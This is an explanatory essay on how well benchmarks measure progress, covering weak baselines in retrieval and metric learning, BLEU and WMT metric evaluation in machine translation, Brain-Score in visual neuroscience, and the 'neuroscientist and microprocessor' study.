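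Weak baselines also spread to later papers. Several used one of the seven methods as their state-of-the-art comparison, although tuned simple methods beat it on one dataset and the linear model beat it on the other. A newer method can improve on an older one of the same family while both remain worse than something simpler. Similarly, in interpretability research, simple methods have beaten sparse autoencoders on some tasks.

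### Metric learning

Copying the previous paper's results table, as Lin recommends, doesn't help if the table is wrong. Metric learning trains networks to place similar images close together so that, for example, a photograph of a bird can retrieve others of the same species. Papers in this field often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training formula from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced some of the low figures for older methods to a 2016 paper that had implemented them badly, using only a small fraction of the available image pairs. Later researchers mostly cited the 2016 paper's numbers instead of running the older methods themselves.

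Other comparisons were also unfair. One widely cited paper used a newer network than its competitors did. On a standard set of bird photographs, the newer network scored 48.7% before any metric learning, while the older one scored 41.1%. Most researchers also checked accuracy on the test set during training and reported the best figure.

Musgrave and colleagues retrained 14 methods with the same network and training set-up, tuned each one without looking at the test images, and averaged ten runs. On the birds, the 2006 formula came first with 68.1%. On photographs of cars it got 81.8% against 85.5% for the best newer method, and on product photographs 73.1% against 76.2%. The runs varied by only a few tenths of a point, so the newer methods had made some progress on two of the three datasets, though it amounted to three or four points in 13 years. Musgrave and colleagues add that many papers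 had explained their gains theoretically, and that these explanations must also be wrong where there was no gain.

### A gain that held

Neural retrieval did eventually make a large advance. In October 2018 Google introduced BERT, a language model trained on a lot of ordinary text, which others could adapt to new tasks with fairly few labelled examples. Rodrigo Nogueira and Kyunghyun Cho used it to rank passages for MS MARCO, a benchmark of real questions from Microsoft's search engine with a public leaderboard. A system scores 1 on a question if its top result is relevant, 1/2 if the first relevant passage comes second, and so on down to tenth place. The best average test score was 0.281 on January 2, 2019, and BERT raised it to 0.359 five days later (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020, *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*).

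At least two other teams confirmed the result within weeks, which was easy because Google had released the trained model. The gains also carried over to the older TREC collections. *Applying BERT to Document Retrieval with Birch* (Akkalyoncu Yilmaz, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reported state-of-the-art results on TREC's news articles. In December 2019, a year after his complaint, Lin published *The neural hype, justified!* to "publicly recant my heretical beliefs".

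He had been wrong about where neural retrieval was heading, but his recantation doesn't validate the gains reported in the earlier papers. A second group had meanwhile repeated the comparison with more of the pre-BERT models and different code, and most of the models still lost to keyword search when training data was limited. On the benchmark, a real advance was obvious within days, but it came from general work on language models, not from years of small improvements in retrieval.

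### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons confirm that some neural rankers, but not all, bring large gains. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) used 1,656 queries about research on *Dictyostelium*, a slime mould. BM25, a keyword formula from the 1990s, scored 0.593. Adding a small neural ranker lowered this to 0.541, while the strongest ranker raised it to 0.707. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) compared 11 neural rankers on 551 tasks and found that the benefit depends on the task and the type of ranker.

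Old, incomplete relevance judgments can reverse the ranking of two models. TREC's assessors could judge only some of the documents, and the scoring treats the rest as irrelevant. *Rank1* (2025) introduced rankers that reason before they answer, and one of them scored 66.0 on a 2019 TREC collection, against 77.2 for an older model. Almost a fifth of the new model's top results had no judgment. After its developers labelled the missing documents and rechecked apparent mistakes, it scored 80.1 and the older model 76.9. The developers were grading their own system, so the exact lead should be treated with some caution.

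*A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) examined newer recommendation models that try to infer what a user wants at the moment. It again found badly tuned baselines and suggested that progress may be very limited. The survey *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that reproducibility studies have made research more transparent but still rely on a narrow set of datasets and methods.

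### What image classification did differently

ImageNet's organisers scored every contest entry on the same images and published the whole ranking, so entrants could not leave stronger competitors out of the comparison. In retrieval, the 108 papers that Armstrong's group examined used 83 different test collections, because researchers combined and trimmed the 11 original ones. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found more than 20 public datasets in their 18 papers, and most of these datasets appeared in only one or two papers. Metric learning had three standard datasets, but nobody was responsible for rerunning old methods under the same conditions as new ones.

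Tracking the best scores helps even when they stop rising. Kharazmi and colleagues point to music retrieval, where contest organisers charted these scores and noticed that progress on some tasks had stalled, and researchers moved on to new problems. In document retrieval, few people remarked on a similar plateau until Armstrong's group looked for it.

Image classification also had larger gains to detect. AlexNet's lead of roughly ten percentage points would be hard to produce by neglecting a baseline, and BERT's lead was similarly obvious. A gain of one or two points, the kind that is supposed to compound, can much more easily come by accident from a better network or a few extra days of tuning.

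## Machine translation: a field that had to test its own metric

A sentence has many good translations, so machine translation researchers can't check a system's output against a single right answer, as they could in image classification. They need a proxy metric, as interpretability researchers do when they score explanations. For nearly two decades that proxy was BLEU, a formula from 2002 that counts short runs of words shared with a human translation. In 2007 researchers began a yearly contest to check metrics against human judgement. Other metrics beat BLEU every time, but most researchers kept using it. By 2026 better metrics existed, but the field's main translation contest still relied on people for its final ranking.

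### How BLEU works

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) compares a system's output with a reference, which is a translation by a person. It counts n-grams, meaning runs of n words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference, so a system gains nothing by repeating words, as in "the the the". The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where c is the number of words in the output and r the number in the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

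Suppose the reference is "the ferry leaves the harbour at six every morning", and three systems translate the same source sentence.

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the ferry leaves the port at six every morning | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 60 |
| the ferry leaves the harbour at nine every morning | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 66 |
| each day the boat sails from port at 6 a.m. | 2/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0 |

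The second translation would make a passenger miss their boat, but it scores higher than the first because its error is nearer the end of the sentence and breaks fewer four-word sequences. The third is a good translation but scores zero. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) makes the same point with a translation that deserves a high score but shares only one word with the human version.

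The formula includes a brevity penalty because its other terms don't account for missing words. If a system wrote only "the ferry leaves the", every word and phrase in its output would match the reference, but the penalty would lower its score from 100 to 29.

In real use, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, so one unusual wording matters much less than in this example. BLEU's designers also meant it to use several references per sentence, which would cover more of the good wordings. But Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, note that in recent years people have used only one.

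*Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016) lists the practical reasons researchers accepted such a crude measure. BLEU shows at once whether a new feature helps, lets separate groups compare systems cheaply, and removes the subjectivity of human raters. Developers also used BLEU to tune their systems, automatically adjusting the settings until the score stopped rising.

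### A contest for metrics

WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, has run since 2006, at first as a workshop. In its main contest, teams translate new texts and people rate the results. In the metrics task, which started a year later, developers use their metrics to score the same translations, and the organisers rank the metrics by how well their scores agree with those human ratings. This works because a bilingual reader can judge a translation without knowing how the system produced it. An explanation of a neural network is harder to check, since a reader can find it clear and convincing even if it is false.

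In 2019 the raters scored each translation from 0 to 100 on a slider. The organisers adjusted for strict and lenient raters and averaged the scores, typically using 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system. They measured agreement between metric scores and human scores by Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the two lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Most metrics that used a reference translation had correlations above 0.8.

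Mathur and colleagues showed that one terrible system can produce a high correlation between a metric and human ratings. In an invented example, people rate four systems at 70, 71, 72 and 73, and a metric gives them 31, 30, 30 and 31. The correlation is zero, so the metric is no help in choosing among them. Adding a broken system that people rate at 40 and the metric scores at 15 raises the correlation to 0.99, though the metric is still no help in choosing among the other four.

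To find such outliers, Mathur and colleagues computed

z = (s − median(s)) / MAD, with MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|),

where s is a system's human score, and removed any system with z above 2.5 or below −2.5. The broken system in the example gets a z of about −21. The usual rule, based on the mean and standard deviation, would have kept it. Its own low score drags down the mean and inflates the standard deviation so much that it ends up less than two standard deviations below the mean.

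The 2019 contest for English to German had 22 systems, two of them outliers. Without those two, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation for ESIM, a trained neural network, fell only from 0.99 to 0.93, so the gap between the two metrics grew from 0.02 to 0.12. YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference, dropped from 0.92 to −0.01. For some languages, removing outliers made little difference, and for Gujarati to English, removing the one outlier raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

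Researchers usually need a metric to tell whether a new system is slightly better than the previous one, and seldom to spot a broken one. Mathur and colleagues therefore compared 1,362 pairs of systems. When BLEU gave one system a statistically significant lead of up to three points, people saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Even with leads of three to five points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. BLEU also missed real improvements. In half of the pairs whose BLEU scores did not differ significantly, people still preferred one system.

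Most papers reported gains of one or two points. By this estimate, such a gain was a true improvement only about half the time, which is a serious problem for the idea that small gains compound. The estimate may somewhat understate BLEU's reliability, because it relies on the human ratings being correct, and a couple of thousand ratings can miss a small but real difference. An audit has since looked for a similar weakness in SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders.

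Three newer metrics made fewer mistakes than BLEU. But more than half of each metric's mistakes were shared by all five metrics in the comparison, so checking a result with a second metric is less reassuring than it might seem.

### What 769 papers did

The metrics task had little effect on how most researchers evaluated their own systems. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) read 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared at least two translation systems. They recorded which metrics each paper used, whether people had judged the translations, and whether the paper tested for statistical significance. They also recorded whether it copied scores from earlier papers, whether it used a standard scoring tool, and whether systems compared through copied scores had used the same data.

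| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Reported BLEU | 98.8% |
| Used BLEU alone, with no other metric or human evaluation | 74.3% overall, 82.1% in 2019–2020 |
| Tested significance | At most 65.0% in any year (2011), with a sharp fall after 2016 |
| Compared with copied scores | Few before 2015, nearly 40% in 2019–2020 |
| Claimed a better method while comparing systems that used different data | 38.5% in 2019–2020 |

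Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics. 89% of these never appeared in a translation paper at the field's main conferences, apart from the papers that introduced them. Marie and colleagues think researchers kept using BLEU because it let them compare their results with earlier work and because they felt they knew what a one-point gain meant. Some reviewers also asked for BLEU scores.

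BLEU scores from different papers were only partly comparable, because they depend on details that papers often leave out. This was a problem for the practice Jimmy Lin had praised among language researchers, of copying the previous best paper's results and adding a row. Marie and colleagues took one system's Japanese-to-English translations and changed only how the text was split into words and punctuation before scoring. The score rose from 25.5 to 27.8, a bigger gain than most papers reported.

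Training data matters in the same way. Many researchers drop very long sentences before training and don't mention it. When Marie and colleagues lowered the maximum length from 100 word pieces to 60, an English-to-German system's score fell from 30.8 to 26.6. Researchers who copy a score from another paper without matching this setting could easily credit their own method with the difference.

A large gap in BLEU can even come from a single sentence. Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence in the Japanese-to-English output with the same word repeated 10,000 times, and the score fell by 6.8 points. Significance tests are meant to catch misleading gaps like this, and one found no reliable difference between the two versions.

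In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4%) had all of these problems: they relied on BLEU alone, tested nothing for significance, copied scores without using the standard tool and compared systems trained on different data. Marie and colleagues acknowledge that these papers' conclusions may still be right, but the evidence in the papers isn't enough to establish that. Researchers did choose stronger baselines by the end of the decade than they had in 2010. Document retrieval, by contrast, had a more settled measure but weak baselines.

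The standard tool, SacreBLEU, dates from 2018. It fixes the processing steps and prints a code recording the settings, so scores with the same code are comparable. The field therefore took 16 years to agree on a consistent way to compute its main score, and even in 2020 many papers did not use SacreBLEU.

### From statistical to neural translation

Translation nevertheless improved a great deal, and the biggest change was the switch from statistical to neural systems. A statistical system learned from paired texts how phrases correspond across the two languages, and from more text which word sequences sound natural. It combined these estimates into a score for each candidate translation. A neural system instead uses a single network trained to produce the translation from the source sentence.

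Researchers had tried neural translation by 1997, but statistical systems led until the mid-2010s. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, give two reasons: neural networks needed more computing power, more data and better training methods than anyone had in the 1990s, and statistical systems had built up years of tuned settings and supporting software, much of which a newcomer had to rebuild to compete. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever and colleagues published a neural translation system, as did Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues. By 2017 most WMT entries were neural.

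Lotfi and colleagues use this history to argue more broadly that benchmarks put unfashionable ideas at a disadvantage, though they accept that benchmarks "eventually validated" neural translation. The evidence that benchmarks validated neural translation is stronger than the evidence that they delayed it. Neural systems overtook statistical systems even though developers had tuned the statistical systems directly to raise BLEU. Low scores may have held back neural systems that deserved more attention, but with 1990s hardware a neural system would probably have lost to its statistical rivals in a human evaluation too.

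BLEU seems to have often underrated rule-based systems, which rely on hand-written grammars and dictionaries. Mathur and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why BLEU agreed poorly with human judges on English and German for most of the years from 2006 to 2012. By 2016 the judges preferred statistical systems to most of the few rule-based ones still competing. A proxy can therefore work well for comparing systems of one kind but badly for comparing different kinds, and agreement with human judges measured in one year may not last once the systems change.

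The neural work was also useful beyond translation. Bahdanau's system introduced attention, which lets a network focus on the most relevant source words as it writes each word of the translation. Other researchers built the transformer, the design behind today's language models, around attention, and AlphaFold 2 uses an adapted form of it to predict protein structures.

### Metrics that learn from people

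Developers also used the human ratings that WMT had collected each year to train neural networks to predict how a person would rate a new translation. COMET is the best-known of these metrics. Unlike BLEU, it can detect that "port" and "harbour" are close in meaning.

Teams may also be tempted to optimise their systems for a good learned metric. A system can generate many candidate translations and submit the one that the metric scores highest. If a similar metric is then used to grade the entries, the system's score may rise more than its quality does. The organisers warned of this in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which they released before the human evaluation was finished to help teams write their papers.

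The human results, in Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues' (2025) *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, showed that the warning was justified. The Shy-hunyuan-MT system had come first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but professional annotators rated it considerably below the best systems. It still led the category for smaller models with openly released weights. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, ahead of the other models in 14 language pairs.

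Even the ranking of metrics depends on how one measures agreement with people. WMT has lately used a measure from Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*. It averages

1 − |p_h − p_m|

over all pairs of systems, where p_h is the p-value of a test of whether people rate the first system higher, and p_m is the same for the metric. Suppose the two values are 0.45 and 0.55. People lean slightly towards one system and the metric towards the other, but both see nearly a tie. An older measure counted this as a complete error, while the new one gives 0.9 out of 1.

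Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reproduces results from the 2026 metrics task for eight language pairs. The first column of scores uses this measure for whole systems, and the second averages it with a measure of agreement on individual passages.

| Metric | How it works | Systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Language model acting as judge | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| chrF | Counts shared runs of characters | 0.890 | 0.746 |
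| COMET22 | Network trained on human ratings | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | BLEU computed on word pieces | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| xCOMET XXL | Larger relative of COMET | 0.822 | 0.681 |

A year earlier, Lavie (2025) had reported in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that language models were strong judges of whole systems but worse than reference-based metrics on single passages. In 2026 the best language models led at judging both. Surprisingly, the learned metrics meant to replace BLEU did worse than a version of BLEU at ranking whole systems. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, suggests one reason. Modern systems make so few errors on easy texts that differences in their scores on xCOMET, a learned metric, depend more on which words they use than on mistakes.

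### When the human judges start to struggle

WMT's test sets had become too easy. Cohere's human evaluation of one strong system found that, for widely spoken languages, the 2024 texts were nearly solved, while the 2026 texts were much harder. The two evaluations used slightly different annotators and rating scales, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Since 2025 the organisers have used a model to predict how hard texts are to translate, and have kept the hardest documents from several of their sources. They also collect recent texts, which language models are less likely to have seen in training.

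The human translations no longer set a clear upper limit. In 2025 they were rated best, or indistinguishable from the best, for only six of 15 language pairs. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), machine translations surpassed the human reference on accuracy, but the study also found that the ranking of systems depended on the evaluation method. Seven of the eight systems were statistically indistinguishable in WMT's own ratings, while qualified annotators with enough time could tell more of them apart.

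An automatic judge called FACET also produced mixed results for human work. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that, on the 2026 texts, the judge gave human corrections of machine output an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and translations that people wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3. Correcting a draft may produce better translations, or the judge may score text higher when it resembles machine output. Only human ratings can show which explanation is right.

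WMT (2026) gave automatic scores a smaller role in its 2026 contest. It announced that people would judge every submitted system except obviously broken ones, and that it would publish no automatic ranking beforehand. It also switched to a contrastive rating method, in which annotators evaluate several translations at once (*Contrastive ESA*, 2026). The resulting data contain 102,060 rated items covering 48 systems, with 561,481 marked errors (*In the Blind*, 2026). The new method changes the standard that metrics have to match. *Pterodactyl* (2026), which describes a metric entered that year, notes that its developers could test it only against the older kind of ratings.

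People also disagree about translations. *Hy-MT3* had ten annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. For a typical translation, the ten scores had a standard deviation of about 16 points. The paper's own automatic judge, run ten times, varied by about 3 points. That comparison favors the judge, since ten runs of one program should agree more than ten people do, and BLEU would not vary at all. A fairer test compared each rater's preferences between pairs of translations with those of an expert panel. The judge agreed with the panel on 60% of pairs and the annotators on 55% on average, though three of the ten annotators did slightly better than the judge.

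## Visual neuroscience: scoring models as explanations

Neuroscientists who study how the brain recognises objects can't have judges rate their explanations the way WMT's annotators rate translations, because nobody yet knows the right answer. In 2018 a group based at MIT set up a leaderboard for such explanations, called Brain-Score. It ranks neural networks by how well their internal activity predicts recordings from monkeys' brains, and by how closely their mistakes match people's. Brain-Score gave researchers a common measure, and its first results showed that the most accurate image classifiers were not the best models of the brain. But some high-scoring networks failed to reproduce the results of controlled experiments on how people see, so a high score is weak evidence that a network works like a brain.

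### How Brain-Score works

Visual signals in the primate brain pass through a chain of areas. Two of the later ones, V4 and the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, are involved in recognising objects. A year after AlexNet, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to classify pictures developed internal activity much like that of IT neurons. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) turned this comparison into a benchmark. Its premise was that the networks most similar to the brain in activity and behaviour will also contain the most similar mechanisms.

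The recordings came from two macaques, who looked at 2,560 grey pictures of objects such as cars, faces and fruit on unrelated backgrounds. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, about 50 times in all, while electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. To score a network, the researchers run the same pictures through it and record the activity X of one of its layers. For each neuron they fit a linear regression,

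y = Xw + ε,

where y is the neuron's response, w is a set of weights and ε is noise. They fit the weights on some of the pictures, then use them to predict the neuron's responses to the rest. The neuron's score is the correlation between the predicted and measured responses. An area's score is the median over its neurons, using whichever layer of the network does best.

For the behavioural part, 1,472 people on Mechanical Turk saw a picture for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it had shown. A network scores well if it has trouble with the same pictures people do, so one that never made a mistake would not get a perfect score.

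Neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so even a perfect model could not predict the recordings exactly. The highest correlation any model could reach is called the noise ceiling. To estimate it, researchers often split the repeated showings into two halves, average each half and correlate the averages. If that correlation is r, the ceiling is

√(2r / (1 + r)),

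where the fraction makes up for each half containing only half the data. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, describe the usual next step, which is to divide each neuron's correlation by its ceiling.

Suppose a neuron fires 10, 20, 30 and 40 times a second for four new pictures, and the regression predicts 20, 10, 30 and 40. The correlation is 0.8. If the two halves of the recordings correlate at 0.68, the ceiling is 0.90, and the network scores 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for that neuron.

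DenseNet-169, the top network in 2018, scored 0.663 on V4, 0.606 on IT and 0.378 on behaviour. Its Brain-Score was the plain average of the three, 0.549. This first version of Brain-Score did not divide the neural scores by their ceilings, which Schrimpf and colleagues reported as 0.892 for V4 and 0.817 for IT. Dividing would give 0.74 for both areas. However, they seem to have calculated these ceilings without taking the square root. Taking it raises the ceilings to 0.94 and 0.90 and lowers DenseNet-169's divided scores to 0.70 and 0.67.

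Maier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this mix-up is common. They also find that the standard methods can set the ceiling too low, which makes a model look closer to complete than it is. One of these methods treats every difference between showings as noise, even if part of it comes from a lasting difference between the people or animals tested.

The average also hides that the ranking of these brain models depended largely on their behavioural scores, which measure how closely a network's mistakes resemble people's. Across the 25 networks in the 2018 table, the behavioural scores spanned 0.21, while the V4 and IT scores each spanned only about 0.06. AlexNet came 23rd although its IT score was just 0.017 below the best.

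### Better classifiers, worse brain models

Schrimpf and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between ImageNet accuracy and Brain-Score among networks with less than 70% accuracy, but no significant correlation above 70%. PNASNet, the most accurate network in the study at 82.9%, ranked 13th on Brain-Score. Many of the networks below 70% were small ones that the researchers had built themselves and measured at various stages of training, so the strong correlation there partly reflects the unsurprising fact that a trained network predicts the brain better than a half-trained one.

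By 2025 the relation seemed to have reversed. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) looked at the networks that scored best on Brain-Score at each level of ImageNet accuracy. Up to about 70% accuracy, more accurate networks predicted IT better, and at that level they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above it, more accurate networks predicted IT worse.

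They then tested hundreds of publicly available networks on other recordings from IT and found a similar reversal. Of these networks, 111 classified images about as accurately as people and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the IT recordings no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues suspect that the most accurate networks rely on visual features that people don't use, such as background textures. To check, they asked people to highlight the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object, and compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. Agreement was highest for a moderately accurate network and dropped steeply among more accurate ones. Networks trained to match the human maps also predicted IT better.

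Maier and colleagues, one of whom helped create Brain-Score, describe a more encouraging trend, in which brain scores have risen steadily over the past five years as networks and training data have grown. Both accounts may be right, since theirs summarises work on hearing and language as well as vision. Scores could also rise overall while ImageNet accuracy stops predicting them well.

Researchers had hoped that progress in computer vision would also produce better models of the brain. Scoring models against brain data on the leaderboard showed that it no longer reliably did. A benchmark can be useful in this way even if it doesn't measure understanding.

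### The case against prediction

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, most of them psychologists, argued in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023) that the whole approach was misguided. They pointed out that a digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, although their mechanisms are entirely different. To learn whether two systems share a mechanism, a researcher has to change one thing at a time and see whether both respond the same way. Brain-Score instead averages over pictures that differ in shape, colour, texture and position at once, so a high average doesn't show which of these the network used.

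One of the behavioural datasets in Brain-Score came from such a controlled experiment. Its designers showed people and networks photographs, line drawings and other versions of the same objects to find out how much shape matters. Brain-Score pooled the results from all the versions into one number, which lost the comparison the experiment was designed to make.

Bowers and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a network scored well by relying on a shortcut. Researchers added a small patch to each training picture, and the patch's position indicated the picture's category. The network learned to rely on the patch and largely ignore the object. The researchers then measured whether pairs of pictures that produced similar activity in the network also did so in macaque IT. With the patches in certain positions, the network matched IT as well as networks trained on normal photographs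 did. The researchers had chosen those positions to mimic the pattern in IT, so the result doesn't show that the leading models on Brain-Score rely on such shortcuts, only that a high similarity score can't rule them out.

Brain-Score also has more practical problems. When Bowers and colleagues wrote, its IT results came from five studies that together used three monkeys and two very similar sets of pictures. Even untrained networks, which can't recognise anything, often predict brain data fairly well. Networks' scores on the site's two benchmarks for V1, an early visual area, had a correlation of only 0.42. One version of MobileNet was in the top ten on the first and outside the top 110 on the second. The order of the networks depended heavily on which recordings the benchmark used, whereas the image classifiers that Recht and colleagues retested kept nearly the same order on new photographs.

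### What high-scoring networks got wrong

CORnet-S is a useful test case because its developers used Brain-Score to guide its design. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) reports that the model came first on the leaderboard and has four parts meant to correspond to four areas of the visual system. Yet it classifies objects mostly by texture, while people rely on shape. The best-known test of this difference uses a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. People call it a cat, but a standard network called it an elephant with 64% confidence.

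Training can make networks rely more on shape, though apparently not on the aspects of shape that people use. In one study, networks still recognised many silhouettes after researchers rearranged the parts, but did much worse when the outlines were jagged. People showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that they use the overall shape while the networks use local details.

People are also sensitive to how parts fit together. In another experiment, they learned to recognise figures made of a few connected lines. They rarely mistook an altered figure for the original when one line had moved from above its neighbour to below it, but often did when two lines had moved while keeping their relations to the others. Networks mistook both kinds of altered figure for the original, even after training on such relations.

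In a third example, people judge whether one short vertical line is to the left or right of another. Surrounding the lines with a square makes this harder, but adding more squares makes it easier again, probably because people group the squares together and see the lines separately. Standard networks don't reproduce this effect. LAMINART, a model that psychologists and neuroscientists designed to explain such grouping, reproduces some of it.

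Brain-Score can't evaluate some psychological models because they don't take photographs as input. One of them describes objects as arrangements of simple three-dimensional parts, and accounts for many findings on how people recognise objects. A leaderboard can only rank explanations that fit its format, and Brain-Score's format leaves out some theories with experimental support.

Averaging is easier to fix than this exclusion. A benchmark could score networks on whether they reproduce the effect of a change, such as adding the extra squares, instead of on average performance. But somebody would have to decide which effects matter and how to weigh them, and that depends on a theory of vision.

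### The replies and the dispute since

The journal published Bowers and colleagues' article with replies from other researchers. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended deep networks as a general framework for psychology, broad enough to cover all of cognition as well as individual phenomena. The title of another reply describes such networks as "not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses". On that view, the failure of CORnet-S is evidence against that model but not against the approach. This defence is reasonable, but if the framework can express almost any hypothesis, a network's place on a leaderboard isn't much evidence for the framework either.

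Others accepted more of the criticism. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks*, thought the mismatch with human vision was getting worse as networks grew, but that researchers could repair it. They improved networks by training them on human highlighting maps, which gives some support to the idea that repair is possible. Slagter (2023) wanted a bigger change, to models in which seeing is an active process guided by what the brain already knows.

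Networks have also passed some controlled tests. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* (2024) tested image changes that affect people's confidence and accuracy differently. The networks responded as people did, apparently for the same reason. But the study raises the possibility that the images themselves produce the effect, in which case very different systems would show it too.

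Some recent work tries to set a better standard. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a test that a model passes if it resembles a brain as closely as one brain resembles another. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) also uses comparisons between brains as its reference. It notes that models differing in many respects get similar scores, and that researchers rarely check claims of brain-likeness with interventions. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) is one exception. It used a model to guide electrical stimulation of the brain and changed what the animals did, which is a much harder test than predicting recordings.

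*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compared eight network designs trained to predict the activity of neurons in the mouse's visual cortex. Designs that predicted this activity better also tended to contain more usable information about orientation, contrast and motion, but designs that predicted it about equally well could differ in how much they contained.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, started from one trained network and gradually changed its weights while keeping its outputs almost the same. In image classifiers, the internal activity ended up further from the original than that of separately trained networks with other designs. Networks that behave almost identically can therefore differ greatly inside, which is a good reason to compare activity as well as behaviour, as Brain-Score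 does. It also means a neural score for one trained network may not hold for others of the same design.

By 2026 few people in this dispute argued that prediction was sufficient, but there was still disagreement about whether deep networks are the right place to start. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) restates the critics' complaint that peer review rewards experiments designed to show similarities between networks and people, and so gives researchers little reason to look for differences.

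### A chip whose workings are known

Nobody can check a theory of vision against the right answer. To get around this, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a system people already understood completely, the MOS 6502 processor, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). The Apple I used this chip, and Atari's game console used a nearly identical one. Another team had photographed the 6502 under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors were connected, which made it possible to simulate the chip exactly as it started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

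Jonas and Kording treated the transistors as neurons and the games as behaviours. They had complete, noise-free data and could interfere with any part, so they tested the methods under far better conditions than are ever available in a brain.

| Method | What it found | What was wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
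| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed | They do general jobs, such as addition |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the screen | Some transistors that seemed tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel | The tuned examples had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Looking for joint activity in 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in brains | Nothing about what the transistors compute |
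| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that differed by region, as in brains | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past predicts another's future | Some real connections between parts of the chip | One false link, and one real link missed in *Pitfall* |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal | Little about how the chip processes information |

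Many of these findings would look publishable if they came from a brain. The disabling experiment is the easiest to misread. It found 1,560 transistors that all three games needed, 200 that two needed and 186 that only one needed. If only *Donkey Kong* needs a transistor, that is because the game happens to depend on a circuit that performs a simple operation, and another game might need the same circuit. A researcher who didn't know about computers might mistakenly call it a *Donkey Kong* transistor. The experiment correctly identifies parts that a behaviour depends on, but it doesn't show what those parts do.

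An engineer explains the chip in layers. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and has an arithmetic unit operate on numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. None of the seven methods looks for this kind of organisation, and Jonas and Kording think they would have done better if they had known to search for an adder. They also blame the games, which each use many functions at once. Disabling parts of the chip would have been more informative if it had performed one operation over and over. Bowers and colleagues similarly ask for controlled experiments.

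Jonas and Kording call their use of the methods naive, and a chip differs from a brain in many ways, so their results don't show that neuroscience can't work. But their data were complete, so collecting more would not have helped, and the results looked plausible enough that a reader could not have found the errors from the results alone.

The simulation illustrates why prediction is a poor measure of explanation. It reproduces the state of every transistor at every moment, so it would get a perfect score on any version of Brain-Score made for chips. Jonas and Kording had the simulation from the start, but it didn't explain how the chip worked. They could tell the true findings from the misleading ones only because they already understood the chip, and they suggested that neuroscientists test new methods on processors before trusting them on brains. Interpretability researchers have since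 built tests with planted answers on the same principle.

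## Shared competitions in interpretability

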